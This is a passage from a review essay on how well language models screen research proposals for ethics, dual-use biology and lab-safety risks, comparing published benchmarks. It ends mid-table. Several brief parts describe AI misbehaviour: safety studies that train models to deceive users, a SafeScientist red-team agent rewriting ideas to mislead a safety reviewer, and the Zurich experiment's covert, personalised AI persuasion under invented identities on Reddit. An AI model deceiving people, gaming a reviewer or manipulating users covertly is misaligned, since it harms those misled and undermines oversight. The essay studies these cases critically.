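Specialised training may also matter less as general models improve. Ding and colleagues asked several models 8,498 questions about research ethics. On the general questions, EthicsLLM answered 76.1% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 73.2%, but DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general model that reasons step by step before it answers, reached 83.2%. On questions about interpreting regulations, DeepSeek-R1 scored 82.1% and EthicsLLM 66.1%. When EthicsLLM reasoned first, its scores fell to 69.3% on the general questions and 62.9% on those about regulations. Ding and colleagues suspect that the reasoning examples in its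 training did not match the way the underlying model reasons.

The quiz's grading has a weakness because Doubao-1.6-seed, the ByteDance model that graded the open-ended answers, also wrote the questions and most of the reasoning in EthicsLLM's training data. If it scores answers like its own more highly, EthicsLLM's score would be inflated. This bias can't explain DeepSeek-R1's lead, because DeepSeek-R1 had no such training. It also doesn't affect the dossier results, which human experts judged.

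Ding and colleagues did not run DeepSeek-R1 on the dossiers, and they switched off step-by-step reasoning for the models they did run. We therefore don't know how many breaches a strong reasoning model would catch if it were given Mirror's rules. An institution would most likely want that set-up in late 2026.

### Finding the right passage in study documents

Judging a proposal requires first finding the relevant passages and reading them correctly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* describes a test of this skill on participant information sheets, which explain a study to people before they agree to take part. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot the documents from six clinical trial applications, then gave each model 32 fixed queries based on the standards of the UK's Health Research Authority.

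Claude was more accurate than ChatGPT and Copilot, caught more departures from the guidance and made up less information. Two blinded reviewers rated 77.6% of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 56.7% for ChatGPT and 45.2% for Copilot. On average, Claude took about 7 minutes, ChatGPT 14 and Copilot 23.

The queries were mostly clerical, such as whether the sheet defined its abbreviations, kept to British English, gave a contact for complaints and included the approved wording on data use. On risks, the model had to find and extract the relevant section, so a sheet that left out the most serious side effect could get a perfect set of answers. The results support using such a model for completeness checks with a person reading the output, because even Claude fell short of "very good" on more than a fifth of its answers.

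Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on one fictional protocol and its consent form, both in Japanese, for a trial of the cancer drug trastuzumab. Japan's health ministry had published the documents to train reviewers. Each model ran each task ten times, and one researcher compared the outputs with the source text.

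Every extraction of the trial's design, risks and benefits was fully accurate. GPT-4o got the objectives and background completely right in eight runs of ten and GPT-4 in three, and the remaining runs were partly right. One mistake was to shorten "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab". "BS" marks a biosimilar, a close copy of the original drug from another manufacturer, so the shortened name could refer to a different product.

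The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When Fukataki and colleagues told GPT-4o which numbered sections to read for risks and benefits, it listed the same two benefits in all ten runs. When they only told it to act as a reviewer and extract the benefits to participants, it listed between three and eight, including the protection of personal information and compensation for health risks. Those are safeguards, and a committee that counted them as benefits would judge the balance of risks and benefits too favourably. However, the more precise prompt works only if someone already knows where the information is, and a model following it would miss a risk mentioned in another section.

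Fukataki and colleagues rate the reproducibility of both models as high, which they define as at least eight outputs in ten matching the protocol fully or in part. Ten outputs with ten different small errors would therefore count as highly reproducible. The ministry's training materials include mock expert reviews, but nobody has publicly verified them, and the study did not score the models against them. Fukataki and colleagues plan to test judgement in later work.

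### Missing risks and follow-up questions

Early tests of judgement had to use very short cases. *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research* used a ChatGPT version released on 30 January, which could process only about 2,000 words. It therefore replaced full research plans with scenarios of at most 100 words, which left little room to hide a problem.

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to detect ethical concerns in medical research*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) tried four models on seven validated case studies. They asked the models who could join each study, which participants were vulnerable, what the consent document should disclose, how the risks compared with the benefits, and whether a placebo was justified.

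All four models answered every question, mostly in similar ways. But with a single prompt, they did poorly in some cases at judging whether the placebo group was suitable, identifying risks to participants, and suggesting ways to reduce those risks. These weaknesses are serious because a patient who gets a placebo may go without an effective treatment. Some of the consent documents the models drafted also failed to state potential risks.

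Further prompts improved the answers in all three weak areas. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) gives "how should the consent form be designed?" as an example of a follow-up question that brought out an issue the model had missed. But a tester who asks such a question already knows that something is missing, while a committee member screening a new proposal has no reason to ask about a risk that neither the proposal nor the model has mentioned.

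An office could get around this by asking the same detailed questions about every proposal. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, in *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, recommend a similar approach, breaking the review into small steps and combining several very specific prompts. Thorne and colleagues' test on grant proposals also suggests that smaller steps help, since their model caught more planted defects when it read one section at a time. A fixed list still covers only the problems its writers thought of, and each extra question is another chance for a false alarm.

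### Two ethicists and two models on one proposal

*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) compared two models with two experienced reviewers on a proposal of about 1,700 words. A research group wanted to collect YouTube and TikTok videos that show young girls promoting beauty products or that target young girls, and study how the language in them had changed since 2020. One reviewer was a research ethicist with over ten years of experience in clinical trials, and the other was a philosophy professor who had served on ethics committees for more than five years. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed the proposal five times, with nearly the same instructions as the human reviewers.

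One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, but only three were the same. The table shows how often each issue appeared in the models' reports.

| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o runs (of 5) | Claude runs (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased or noisy data | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerable participants | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasons for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
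| Unfair selection of subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Openness about methods | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The platforms' own rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the methods fit the question | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental cost of AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether this is human subjects research | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All ten model reports raised the three issues on which the ethicists agreed. This is weaker evidence of the models' ability because the instructions to both the ethicists and the models named privacy and vulnerable populations as examples of common concerns. On average, a single report from either model covered about six of the twelve issues in the table. The ten reports together covered ten, so repeated runs and a second model found more issues.

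No model report addressed whether the project was human subjects research, although one ethicist doubted that collecting public posts would count. Every model report discussed whether the researchers could justify going without consent, which assumes that the children are research subjects.

The models also raised data security, plans for sharing the findings and, in one run, conflicts of interest, none of which either ethicist mentioned. Data security seems a fair concern for a study of children's videos, so these shouldn't all be counted as false alarms. But Hey and colleagues noticed that each model report listed six to nine issues, most often eight. They suspect that this has more to do with the usual length of a chatbot's answer than with the proposal. If they are right, the models would also raise about eight issues with a nearly perfect proposal.

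The comparison records only whether a report mentioned an issue, so a passing remark about privacy scores the same as a detailed argument, and a fatal problem the same as a minor one.

### Mirror's simulated committee

Mirror has a second mode for proposals that need more than rule checking. Language-model agents play the committee members that Chinese regulations require, including experts in ethics, medicine, law and life sciences, and a representative of the public. Each agent first reviews the proposal alone on ten topics, such as informed consent and compensation, then discusses its concerns with another agent that plays the lead researcher. A secretary agent writes up any concerns that remain unresolved.

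Senior ethics experts wrote ten test proposals with problems that no explicit rule covers. Ding and colleagues had ethics experts compare the reports from Mirror and two general models side by side, without scores, and described two of the ten cases in detail.

The first case was a study of a hereditary disease in families, with optional genetic tests. Both general models flagged consent, privacy and the security of genetic data. Mirror also flagged that the tests could reveal that a child is not biologically related to a parent, and that the proposal had no plan for telling the family or supporting them. The second case was a trial of a traditional herbal formula. The general models found no major concerns, while Mirror flagged the need for evidence that each ingredient was safe for the patients in the trial.

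A committee would want to hear both points. They show that the system can find a problem the proposal never mentions, but two selected cases can't show how often it does so. There was also no count of unfounded concerns. The cause of the difference is unclear too, because the paper describes each general model as a single reviewer in its methods but refers to "identical committee configurations" in its results. The committee format could explain the difference if the general models reviewed alone, while EthicsLLM's training could explain it if they also worked as committees.

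The agent that plays the lead researcher could invent a plausible safeguard, and the expert agent could then mark a concern as resolved even though the real team had no such plan. In both published cases, the lead researcher agent had no answer, so the concern remained unresolved. An institution could avoid invented safeguards by sending the questions to the actual researchers. The other agents are also less independent than human committee members, since agents that run on the same model may share its errors.

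### EthicAlly and 25 invented proposals

Grohmann heads the ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research organisation, and built EthicAlly for social scientists, some of whom have no ethics committee. The researcher enters a field, a country and a proposal's text, and Claude Sonnet 4 produces a report in about a minute, with suggested changes and a risk score from 1 to 5. The model's instructions separate principles that every study must meet, such as informed consent, from those that apply only to some, such as cultural sensitivity. Grohmann had Claude write the first version of these instructions, on the theory that the model is the best judge of what information it needs, but did not compare the result with instructions written by a person.

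For the test, ChatGPT-4o wrote 25 fictional proposals, each built around an ethical problem that Grohmann had specified. EthicAlly identified the problem in 24 of them, but missed it in a scheme to give homeless people incentives to join the labour market. Grohmann considered this scheme an attempt to make people conform to social norms, but conceded that many human reviewers would have found it harmless.

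In one proposal, a doctor wants to interview patients recovering from joint replacements. The proposal includes a proper consent procedure and an assurance to patients that their answer will not affect their care, but it also states that the interviewer is the lead consultant on their ward. EthicAlly flagged this as a fundamental flaw, because patients may not feel free to refuse the doctor who treats them, and recommended that an independent researcher recruit and interview them. A completeness check would have missed this problem because the proposal had no missing parts.

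The overall result of 96% is far higher than the 21% of planted defects that a model caught in Thorne and colleagues' grant proposals. Claude Sonnet 4 is stronger than the small model in that study, which probably explains part of the gap. EthicAlly's task was also easier, because ChatGPT built each of these short texts around its flaw, whereas Thorne and colleagues altered details in real applications. A flaw such as a dependent relationship is easier to notice on a single page than in a full submission with a dozen attachments.

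Grohmann also chose the flaws, built the tool and judged its answers. The test included no sound proposals, so it couldn't measure how many false alarms EthicAlly raises. In the ward doctor example, EthicAlly's report also listed concerns about patient selection, psychological harm and the right to withdraw, and a long list is more likely to include the planted flaw.

### The results side by side

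| Test | Models | Sample | Reference standard | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, expedited mode (2026) | EthicsLLM inside Mirror | 100 real dossiers | Breaches marked by experts | Sensitivity 94%, precision 76% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* (models from 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot | 6 trial applications, 32 queries | Health Research Authority standards, two blinded reviewers | 78%, 57% and 45% of answers "very good" |
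| Fukataki and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4, GPT-4o | 1 mock protocol and consent form, 10 runs per task | Source text, one evaluator | 30% to 100% of runs fully accurate, depending on model and task |
| Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) | Four models | 7 case studies | Validated cases | Weak on placebo use and risks until prompted again |
| Hey and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 real proposal, 5 runs per model | Two ethicists | 10 of the ethicists' 12 issues found across all runs |
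| Ding and colleagues, committee mode (2026) | Mirror, two general models | 10 invented proposals | Experts' opinions, no scores | Extra concerns in two published cases |
| Grohmann (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 invented proposals | One planted flaw each, judged by the tool's author | 24 of 25 flaws found |

None of the results in the table shows how often a model agrees with an ethics committee's decisions. The dossier test compares Mirror with experts who marked rule breaches, and Hey and colleagues compare models with two individual ethicists. Grohmann's test measures whether a model finds a known flaw, and the two tests on study documents mainly measure careful reading. The results from Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan and from Mirror's simulated committee show that models can make plausible and sometimes valuable comments, but they don't include an error rate. Only the dossier test results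 include both sensitivity and precision.

The newest general-purpose model named in the table, Claude Sonnet 4, came out in May 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then and would probably miss fewer of these problems. It is harder to guess whether they would also raise fewer false alarms, because most of these tests didn't measure false alarms.

There is the least evidence on whether a model can safely decide which proposals skip closer review. ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* summarises a study in which three AI platforms gave guidance on expedited review criteria for ten case studies, but it reports no error rates. Hey and colleagues could have compared the models with a real decision, since the institution's committee had approved the beauty-video study as exempt. However, they asked the models about ethical concerns and not about what level of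 review the proposal needed.

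## Screening life-science proposals for misuse and accident risks

A life-science project can endanger people outside the study if someone misuses its results, or if an organism infects a worker or escapes from the laboratory. Testing a model on studies with human participants reveals little about whether it can spot these risks. Researchers have tested models on both misuse and accident risks, but mostly with published abstracts, quiz questions and invented scenarios rather than real proposals.

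### How the official categories work

Almost any finding in biology could help somebody do harm, so dual-use reviewers need a way to pick out the few proposals that warrant concern. Governments usually give them a list of worrying outcomes, such as a microbe that spreads more easily, and sometimes a list of microbes and toxins too. The 2024 US policy used both. COGR, an association of research universities, says the policy vastly expanded the range of agents and experiments that needed review.

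An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement, which the White House approved on 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) moves from lists of agents to a judgement of risk. It covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, and names seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules
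- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

A project must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. If it meets that condition and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, it is *dangerous gain-of-function research* and can't receive federal money. If it could lead to such an outcome but falls outside this stricter definition, an agency may fund it once an independent national body has confirmed that it does.

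The definition of "potential" requires experts in the field to expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A reviewer therefore has to estimate a probability from the experimental plan and then judge how bad the consequences would be, which takes more than recognising the name of a dangerous virus.

Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must declare in writing whether the proposal falls into either category. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution write a first analysis of risks and benefits. A proposal that an agency wants to fund then needs a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and the national body should make its recommendation within 90 days. Agencies must also look for dangerous research that applicants failed to declare, and a model could plausibly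 help them find it.

Both kinds of error could disrupt research. A team that fails to recognise and report dangerous research may lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. A false alarm during a funded project could stop the work while the institution investigates. The national body may randomly audit up to 25% of the "no" declarations each year. If institutions used a model to check these declarations, the audits could show how often it misses something, because they would re-examine proposals that nobody had flagged.

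The new system was not fully running in late 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance in one place and 180 days in another, so the deadline was either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, says in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it has identified as potentially dangerous will stay paused until its own requirements are in place.

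Experts disagree about how clear the categories are. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a statement from the federal health preparedness agency ASPR, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". But the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks it could prove too lax or too strict in practice, although he has long argued for tighter oversight, according to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026). About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warns that shutting down research in the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, in a public statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

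Testers therefore lack a good reference standard. A model that agreed with all 40 pauses might only be copying excessive caution. Earlier decisions are also scarce. According to Reason (2025), the federal panel responsible for such experiments after 2017 reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of them.

### Scoring 1,000 biology preprints

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried dual-use screening on biology papers. They collected 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review, and used only the titles and abstracts.

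A word filter first searched for names of agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms. The terms came from the 2024 US policy and the control list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. The filter kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 (no evidence of concern) to 5 (explicit evidence) on 17 criteria:

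- nine dual-use outcomes, such as greater virulence or resistance to treatment
- three criteria for pathogens that could cause a pandemic
- five "governance" criteria for technical detail that could help someone misuse an agent

The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. Sharma and colleagues flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

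GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers (23.2%). It flagged 114 for a dual-use outcome, 142 for a pandemic criterion and 53 for technical detail. It flagged 13 papers for all three.

The 23.2% applies only to papers that had already passed the word filter. If the model had flagged the other 1,361 at the same rate, the total would be about 550 papers, or 1% of the original collection. That estimate leaves out any dangerous paper whose title and abstract contained none of the listed words, because such papers never reached the model.

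The scoring instructions also make it easy for a paper to be flagged. One pandemic criterion requires only that the pathogen be able to spread widely among people, so a harmless study of a notorious virus can meet it. Of the 142 papers with a pandemic flag, 86 had no flag for a dual-use outcome.

A worked example in the instructions shows the same problem. It concerns a paper comparing how bird flu strains from different hosts spread between laboratory animals. The title does not describe an attempt to enhance a strain, but the sample answer gives the paper a 3 for deliberate enhancement, on the grounds that differences between the strains imply a potential for adaptation. A score of 3 is enough for a flag. Counting such indirect evidence may help catch dangerous work that an abstract describes vaguely, but it will also produce many false alarms.

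### Does the model agree with itself?

Sharma and colleagues measured the consistency of the three runs with *Krippendorff's alpha*. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it also works for more than two sets of ratings and for scores on a scale:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

If two runs each flag 10 of 100 papers, with 5 in common, they disagree on 10 papers, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. The expected disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from all 200 (20 flags and 180 passes) differ, which is 2 × 20 × 180 ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.181 ≈ 0.45. For scores from 0 to 5, a disagreement between 0 and 5 counts more than one between 2 and 3.

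An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones.

GPT-4.1's alphas ranged from 0.33 to 0.797, so no criterion reached the 0.80 standard. Only eight reached 0.67, one of them by rounding up from 0.668. The two lowest were for details of how to make or acquire an agent (0.33) and how to turn it into a weapon (0.40). These values may be low partly because such details are rare. If nearly all papers score 0, the disagreement expected by chance is tiny, and a few conflicting scores can lower alpha sharply. Even so, a committee couldn't rely on one run to identify the few papers that contain such details.

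Some criteria have different names in different parts of the paper, which makes it harder to tell which dual-use outcomes the model scored consistently. The fourth criterion is called "enhanced transmissibility" in the alpha results but "altered host range" in the scoring instructions.

All three runs came from the same model, so alpha doesn't show whether the scores are right. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, scored the same papers and reached an alpha of 0.80 on two criteria. The paper reports that it reached 0.67 on ten, but the listed values show only five. Both models were fairly consistent on whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic, with alphas of 0.78 for GPT-4.1 and 0.84 for GPT-OSS-120B. Yet GPT-4.1's average score across all 17 criteria was 1.162, about six times GPT-OSS-120B's 0.19. At least one of them must be badly calibrated, and an office that switched models would have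 to choose a new cut-off for flags.

### What the control groups show

Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 random bioRxiv papers that the word filter had excluded and 500 random papers from arXiv, which mainly hosts work in subjects such as physics, mathematics and computer science. The excluded biology papers averaged 0.020 and the arXiv papers 0.001, far below the average of 1.162 that GPT-4.1 gave the papers that passed the filter.

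Scores rise as papers get closer to dangerous pathogens, which is good evidence that the models recognise the topic. This doesn't show that they judge danger correctly, because almost none of the control papers could easily be mistaken for dangerous work. A harder test would compare two studies of the same virus, one that measures how well a vaccine works and one that would help the virus evade the vaccine. A model that gave both studies a 4 would still produce the pattern that Sharma and colleagues found.

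They also compared each group's scores with random scores, which would average 2.5, and found a significant difference every time. This doesn't show that the scores were accurate, because a program that gave every paper a zero would also differ significantly from random.

The low averages don't rule out false alarms. An average of 0.020 over 17 criteria and 500 papers adds up to 170 points. A paper needs only 3 points on one criterion to be flagged, so as many as 56 of the excluded biology papers (11%) could have been flagged. The real number is probably much smaller, but a count of flags would have been more informative than an average.

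The largest gap is that experts have not checked the results on a large scale. The 232 flags could be mostly correct or mostly false alarms, and nobody knows how many of the other 768 papers were dangerous. The study therefore provides no estimates of sensitivity, specificity or precision. Sharma and colleagues say the scores reflect "algorithmic consensus, not definitive risk judgments", and they plan to compare them with expert annotations.

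Abstracts also leave out most of what a dual-use panel would need. The methods and supplements show what the researchers did to the agent and how much detail they published, and abstracts rarely describe containment. A full proposal might show that a project with a worrying abstract is acceptable, or that one that sounded routine includes a dangerous step. The criteria also come partly from the 2024 policy, and none of them measures consequences for society, which are half of the 2026 policy's test.

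Sharma and colleagues suggest that biosafety committees could use such scores to decide which submissions experts should read first. Their results support this use better than they support letting low-scoring proposals skip review. If experts eventually read every proposal, a low score for a dangerous one only delays the discovery of the problem.

A better test would need pairs of similar proposals, as in a planted-flaw test. But planting flaws here could mean writing a realistic plan for a dangerous experiment, which may itself be dangerous. Testers could instead ask experts to label existing proposals under confidentiality, and run the model on an offline computer.

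### Recognising laboratory hazards

A biosafety committee has to judge the laboratory as well as the experiment. *Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing* lists the committee's duties under Malaysian guidelines. These include setting containment levels and, for field experiments, deciding whether the risk assessment, risk management and emergency plan are adequate.

American committees may soon have more proposals to review. Current NIH rules cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and a draft policy would extend them to toxins, prions and natural agents that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH also promises less red tape for low-risk research, which would make it more important to sort proposals correctly. NIH was still considering the draft in November.

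*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety in biology, chemistry and physics. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 404 written scenarios with 3,128 open questions. GPT-4o drafted much of the material, and human experts checked it. The biology material covers laboratories up to level 3 of the four biosafety levels, which excludes the few that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

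GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, with 86.55%, where guessing would give 25%. One type of open question described a specific unsafe action and asked the model to predict its consequences, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on these, with 85.85%. The other type asked the model to find the hazards in a scenario itself, and the highest score was 67.85%, from GPT-4o-mini.

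On average, models covered 70% of the expected points about common hazards but only 53% of those about improper operation (ways people might do the work wrongly). They also tended to focus on one dramatic danger. In a scenario about heating flammable solvents, GPT-4o repeatedly warned of fire but left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour.

Even the top score of 67.85% overstates the model's performance. The test gives credit for each expected hazard a model mentions, so a longer list has a better chance of a high score. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o overtook GPT-4o mini. A committee should limit the length of a model's list in the same way, or at least count the irrelevant items.

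Giving models extra safety material often made them less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues added a standard retrieval system, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 fell. They suspect that correct but general safety advice distracted the models from details of the scenario. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the study, warns that retrieval "isn't a Seatbelt". But rules and passages helped the general models in Ding and colleagues' test, perhaps because Mirror supplied one rule at a time. A biosafety office should compare a model's results with and without its manual before assuming that the manual helps.

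*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, March 2026) found that newer models still fell well short of people. It used a robot's cameras to photograph 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. Models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes, then had to identify the dangers in their own words and plan how to act safely, which could mean stopping or refusing.

| | Multiple choice | Overall safety score, open answers | Plans that passed |
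|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 87.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 74.9% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 32.9% |

GPT-5.2 seems to have underrated the danger of tasks in the two most dangerous of four tiers about 33% of the time, compared with 5.5% for people. Some of these errors probably came from misreading the pictures, such as overlooking transparent glassware, so a model might do better with a written proposal. The results apply more directly to AI agents that run experiments. Newer models would probably score higher too, but the gap between the multiple-choice and open answers is a reason not to treat a quiz score as evidence of good judgement.

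### Judging whether a safeguard is enough

Neither benchmark tests the hardest part of a biosafety review, where a committee has to consider what happens if people use equipment incorrectly or an accident occurs. In a sample question from LabSafety Bench, the model must assume that neither happens and then identify the remaining risks.

Suppose a hospital laboratory wants to grow bacteria from patients' samples. In its proposal, the lab lists infection as a hazard and says that staff will work in a safety cabinet and call the campus safety office after a spill. Another section schedules the work at night, but the office closes at 6 p.m., according to the university's safety manual. A model that only checks for hazards and matching safeguards would pass the proposal. To catch the problem, it must work out when a spill could happen, who would respond, and whether they would be on duty.

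A committee could plant this flaw in a sound proposal, as with the Monday check in the app trial. The original would have a trained person on call all night, while the altered copy would have only the office that closes at six. Both versions name the same hazard and include an emergency plan, so a model that only checks for those two items will give both the same verdict.

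## Screening AI research and research plans made by AI agents

Much AI research involves neither human participants nor dangerous microbes, so no ethics or biosafety committee has to read the plan. Projects that use data about people can fall outside review too. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021) that ethics committees such as Stanford University's usually decline to review projects that study an algorithm rather than human behaviour. When they do review one, the Common Rule excludes long-range effects, which include many of the harms that AI could cause. A team may therefore train a face recognition system on existing photos without any reviewer asking whether a government could use it to track down dissidents.

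### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a panel that looks for harms to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. A university institute that funds AI research releases no money until the researchers have completed the review. Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the panel, tied the review to funding because most AI research at Stanford is not reviewed by an ethics committee, but researchers often need grants.

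The review has five steps:

1. The researchers submit a statement with their grant application. It describes the risks, gives a general principle for reducing them and explains how the project's design follows that principle.
2. The institute judges the applications on merit and forwards the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals.
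4. Some proposals pass with comments. For the others, the researchers must reply, and the exchange continues until the panel accepts their plan for reducing the risks.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute decides.

The panel added the requirement for concrete measures because researchers often named a risk in early statements and then argued that it was unlikely. One team that wanted to develop noninvasive sensing of stress at work acknowledged in its statement that oppressive employers could misuse the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel asked for specifics, the team committed to explaining the privacy features in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although a company could still copy the sensor without the privacy features.

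In its first year, the panel reviewed six large and 35 small grants. All six large projects and ten of the small ones had to reply to its comments, and the panel eventually supported all 41. Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the researchers were judging the review's effect on their own projects and a third of the small projects didn't respond. In interviews about 15 projects, only four people could name a specific change. One said the team might make privacy its main research question.

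Every proposal passed, so the panel's approvals would be useless as a reference standard for a model, but its comments are more informative. In 26 of the 35 small projects, including 18 of the 25 that passed without a reply, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. In their statements, the researchers most often discussed unrepresentative data (18 of 35), while the panellists most often raised harm to particular groups (11 of 35). Two people agreed closely when sorting these comments into themes (average kappa 0.96), but their agreement doesn't show whether a second panel would have raised the same concerns.

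A model might be most useful before the panel meets. Several researchers disliked starting from a blank page and wanted specific questions to answer, such as whether their system discriminates on a protected characteristic. Fourteen of the 35 statements discussed matters for an ethics committee, such as participants' consent. A model could supply the questions and flag the misplaced material, and a mistake at that stage would do little harm because the panel would still read the proposal.

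### Ethics flags at AI conferences

At NeurIPS and some other AI conferences, a reviewer who notices an ethical problem in a paper can flag it for a separate ethics reviewer. This process covers work that never went through an ethics committee or a funder's panel, but it depends on technical reviewers noticing problems while they are mainly judging the paper's quality. It also happens after the experiment, so the conference can demand changes or reject the paper but can't prevent harm caused during the study.

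Reviewers are inconsistent even about quality, which is what they are there to judge. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS had papers reviewed twice. If one set of decisions is treated as correct, the other set rejected 52% of the papers that should have been accepted and accepted 17% of those that should have been rejected. These figures don't cover ethics flags, which could be more or less consistent. Anyone using past flags to measure how many problems a model misses should therefore also have ethics reviewers read some unflagged papers.

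### Hazards in AI research

A study may affect people who don't know that they are part of it. Yamada and colleagues risked this when they submitted three papers written entirely by an AI system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, where reviewers would spend time on them. The team got permission from the organisers and approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics committee. It told the reviewers that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and decided in advance to withdraw all three AI-written papers. A model screening a similar proposal should check who will encounter the AI system, what they will know about it and who has agreed on their behalf.

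The research may also produce a dangerous capability, such as a model that is very good at deceiving people or breaking into computers. The reviewer has to judge how much the project adds to what is already available. One Stanford team wanted to build models that analyse satellite and similar images for environmental research. It argued that authoritarian governments already had the resources to collect data for their own surveillance models. The ESR panel replied that the team was assuming such governments would find other data more attractive, and suggested gathering data on how people in each area were already watched.

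An AI agent that can use a browser or run code may act on real systems during an experiment. It could send messages to strangers, change records or use up a shared computer's storage. The reviewer needs to know which accounts and tools the agent has, whether the websites it uses are real or simulated, and who can stop it.

Some safety research creates harmful behaviour on purpose. Researchers may train a model to deceive its users, for instance, to see whether they can detect the deception. In *SafeScientist*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their defences with an AI agent instructed to rewrite research ideas so that a safety reviewer would rate them as extremely dangerous. A screening model that reacts to alarming words would flag every such study and could delay useful safety work. The screening model should instead check where the team keeps the harmful model or text, who has access,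 and whether the harmful model can affect anything outside the experiment.

### The Reddit persuasion experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether language models could change people's minds in real online discussions. From late 2024 to early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the team didn't tell users or moderators about the experiment until afterwards. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In part of the experiment, a second model guessed a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that the comment could be tailored to them.

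An ethics committee had reviewed this project. The university later said the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the team switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

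The table shows what a check against written rules and a review that uses judgement could each have flagged in a plan for this experiment.

| Part of the plan | Rule check | Judgement-based review |
|---|---|---|
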